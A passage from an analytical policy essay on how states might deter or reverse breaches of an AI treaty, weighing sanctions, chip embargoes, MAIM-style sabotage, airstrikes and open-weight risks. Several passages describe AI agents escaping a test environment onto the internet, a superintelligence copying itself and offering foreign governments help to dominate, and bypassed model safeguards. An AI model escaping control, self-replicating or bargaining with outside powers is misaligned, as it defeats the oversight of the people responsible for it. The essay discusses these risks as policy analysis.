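
[I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the harm from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If the attack costs 1, retaliation costs 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102. If retaliation costs 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. In Tan's winner-takes-all AI race, the equivalent threshold is I/π, or 2, however harmful a disaster would be, because both sides would suffer it whoever deployed first.

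That reasoning applies only to a state that is sure its rival is about to act. Good evidence that a rival is complying may therefore do more to prevent a breach than a heavier penalty would.

Tan also points out that after an existential catastrophe nobody would be left to pay a penalty. Tan therefore proposes that a developer give a deposit to an independent custodian before deploying an AI. The developer loses the deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the model, the deposit has to be at least twice what a disaster would cost each side. A deposit might deter a company from taking moderate risks, but for a disaster that could destroy a country, the government would have to post twice the country's worth, which no government could do.

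Punishment also works only by influencing decisions, and nobody decided to give internet access to the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July. Heavy penalties might make companies more careful beforehand, but they would not contain an AI that had already escaped.

### Connecting or resuming one's own AI

| Response | How soon it might work | What it might achieve | Main weakness |
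|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting or resuming one's own AI | Minutes for a finished system, months for a new one | Takes away the other country's lead | Adds a second dangerous AI |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Punishes the breach | Too slow, and costly to impose on a large economy |
| Cutting off chips | Years | Hinders the next system | Leaves finished systems running |
| Sabotage | Hours, with preparation | Stops a project, or a connected AI that has not spread | Often only delays |
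| Military force | Hours, with preparation | The same as sabotage | Could lead to nuclear war |

The other country's quickest response would be to connect its own finished system to the internet. If a government expected this, it would have less to gain from a breach. But as Gan showed with a model, the threat is credible only if the responding country would be better off carrying it out.

A government may be more willing to connect its own AI to the internet if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium" and calculates it as the harm a disaster would do, multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of working safely. Suppose the harm would be 100, and a government thinks its own AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. The premium is then 100 × 0.2 = 20. Two governments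 could each believe that their own AI was safer, and each might then connect it just because they suspected the other was about to.

If a nation responded to a breach by connecting its own AI to the internet, the first AI would still be online. If the first was acting against its owner's wishes, there would then be two dangerous systems on the internet instead of one.

### Sanctions, and North Korea's exit

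North Korea shows how little sanctions can do against a determined state. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and agreed in 1994 to freeze its production of plutonium. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. It expelled the international inspectors that December, and on January 10, 2003, it announced it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said one day was enough because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the three months were up.

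Other governments then had 45 months before North Korea's first nuclear test, on October 9, 2006. The United Nations Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but took no action. Six countries, including North Korea, began talks that August, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its weapons. Attacking the reactors was unattractive because North Korea's artillery could hit Seoul, the South Korean capital. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test. By the end of 2017 North Korea had tested five more bombs.

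In an essay on countries that stay outside its draft treaty, MIRI cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a state that acquires a forbidden technology. The sanctions may have discouraged other governments from doing the same, but they did not eliminate any of North Korea's bombs. Other countries could not stop North Korea even though it had announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and needed years to prepare a nuclear test. Imposing sanctions on the United States or China would also hurt the countries involved much more than sanctioning a small, isolated economy.

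MIRI's draft has stricter withdrawal terms than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Over 12 months, a departing state would have to help neutralise its large groups of chips, and the other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. But a state leaving in order to race would have little reason to help disable its own chips, so the rule would depend on what the other members were willing to do to that state.

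### Cutting off chips

The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could refuse to sell chips to a country that broke the agreement. But MIRI expects a country's existing stock to shrink only gradually, as chips wear out and become obsolete. For years, then, the ban would hardly affect a finished AI that can run on 16 chips.

A chip embargo is therefore mainly a way to prevent the next dangerous system. The threat of an embargo is also weaker because the United States is already using one against China without any treaty. China would have less to lose from a breach if it had already lost most of its access to American chips.

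### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence centres on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

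Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to use the system peacefully.
3. They would therefore rather disrupt the project than wait for it to succeed.
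4. They are able to, because such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is also lax.
5. Each country would expect its own bid for dominance to fail, and might accept inspections and limits instead.

The threatened attacks form an *escalation ladder*, in which each step is more severe than the last: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government can stop escalating if its rival backs down.

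MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM's supporters want states to act before a superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Because the threat is to stop the project, it could also deter a ruler who expects superintelligence to bring outright victory, provided the ruler believes the project would be stopped first. It could work even if the state whose project was attacked never learned who was responsible.

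### Objections to MAIM and the replies

A **red line** is an act that a state says it will respond to. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing one at "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. A foreign government would also struggle to tell how much of a laboratory's research AIs were doing. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force a rival to accept inspections, but a government would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

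Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to notice and disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the public can't see research changing inside a laboratory the way it would see the grid go down. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no event has marked the point at which a rival should have objected.

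**Hidden and dispersed projects.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect that developers could spread training across many sites, move it after an attack or rebuild what they lost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects are currently too large for this, and that protecting them would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on research. A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that countries might agree to keep their chips in a few places so that each stayed vulnerable.

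Even a successful attack might do little more than delay a project. MIRI points out that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

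The political scientist Iskander Rehman and two colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its project, because the worst it risks by continuing is losing the project, which it would also lose by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project is expensive, and that a country which continued despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it gives up much of the claim that sabotage could stop a determined one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it permanently.

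**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, which would make their threat of a cyberattack empty. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

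Hendrycks and Khoja say that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps would make the response less chaotic. They are right that a frightened state might attack anyway. But a policy of attacking early would also make bad intelligence more harmful, and the previous section described how poor that intelligence is likely to be.

A more basic problem with using MAIM to enforce a ban on connection is that it is meant to stop a project while it still depends on a huge data centre, whereas the ban would let each country finish its system. A government would then have to find and disable an AI that might run on a few chips. A breach would be easier to define than under MAIM, since a system either has a link to outside computers or doesn't, but even harder to detect.

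### Military force

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries in an agreement to stop advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This could work against a small country with one large data centre. It would be harder against the United States or China, which have many data centres and nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either country would readily start a war over research that looked harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they could not be sure that an attack would end the other side's programme. But states have gone to war to stop a rival from becoming dominant, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger of war would be greater if one country could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. *Demonstrating Restraint*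 (2026) also warns that a country might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty.

Neither side could be sure how the other would react. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the questions of how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in wartime if the military used their systems. Governments have had decades to work out such questions for missile bases, but not for commercial data centres that serve both hospitals and an army.

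An attack might also come too late, because an AI that escaped its owner's control could copy itself to other computers before anyone bombed the first one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligence might send its code to foreign governments that have little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. Nobody has built a system that could bargain like that, but copying requires much less ability. Force, sabotage and pulling out the cable can reverse a breach only while governments can reach every copy.

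### Making a breach less rewarding

Governments could also make their countries harder to defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

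Better defences would make punishment a more effective deterrent. In the invented example above, if they reduced the AI's chance of outright victory from 50 to 10 percent, the penalty needed to deter a breach would fall from 10 to about 1.1. They would also help against accidents, which no threat can deter. A country could begin by repairing the flaws its own models find and keeping its nuclear command systems off any network. It could do both without a treaty or its rival's permission, and without knowing who had attacked it. But nobody can test these defences against a superintelligence in advance.

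### States outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments would have more time to respond than after a secret internet connection, but much less than a pause lasting decades would need.

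MIRI's essay adds that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and that a member might secretly move forbidden work there. Under its proposal, members would let those countries use supervised data centres if they joined. If they stayed out, members would refuse to sell them chips or buy their AI services. If one of them approached superintelligence, members would turn to cyberattacks and finally seize or destroy its hardware. The offer should appeal to most countries, because few could build advanced AI without American or Chinese help. It would appeal less to a state that already had a copy of a finished model.

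### Stolen models

Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The defender of MAIM who replied to them counted theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft might calm a race between two countries, but it would make a ban on connecting a dangerous AI to the internet harder to enforce, because each theft creates another owner who could connect it.

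Punishing a thief would not take the model away from them, and it requires knowing who they are. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI could help attackers disguise their identity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses to the theft of model weights, such as sanctions, and describes the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. It recommends a detailed secret plan and a vaguer public one.

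A criminal who uses a model on its developer's computers is easier to stop. Dodge and Hochberg describe how a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. About four of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running its own copy.

### Hosted models and open weights

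Governments have more power over companies on their own territory. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg criticise the order for leaving unclear whether it covered the models themselves or only their use. They also say that no leading model could meet the standard it implied, because users can bypass the safeguards on all of them.

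The order shows that a government can quickly cut off access to a model that customers use over the internet. Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled, so it could end everyone's access without having to find the customers. Such an order could reverse a breach by a company whose government wanted to keep the agreement, but it wouldn't help if the government had ordered the breach itself.

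Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that AIs able to hack computers or design viruses will spread to people who want to cause a catastrophe. If a developer published the weights of such a model, governments could punish the developer under a treaty and order websites to remove the files, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. If the US government had found a comparable fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights, neither it nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn the model for 19 days while somebody fixed it.
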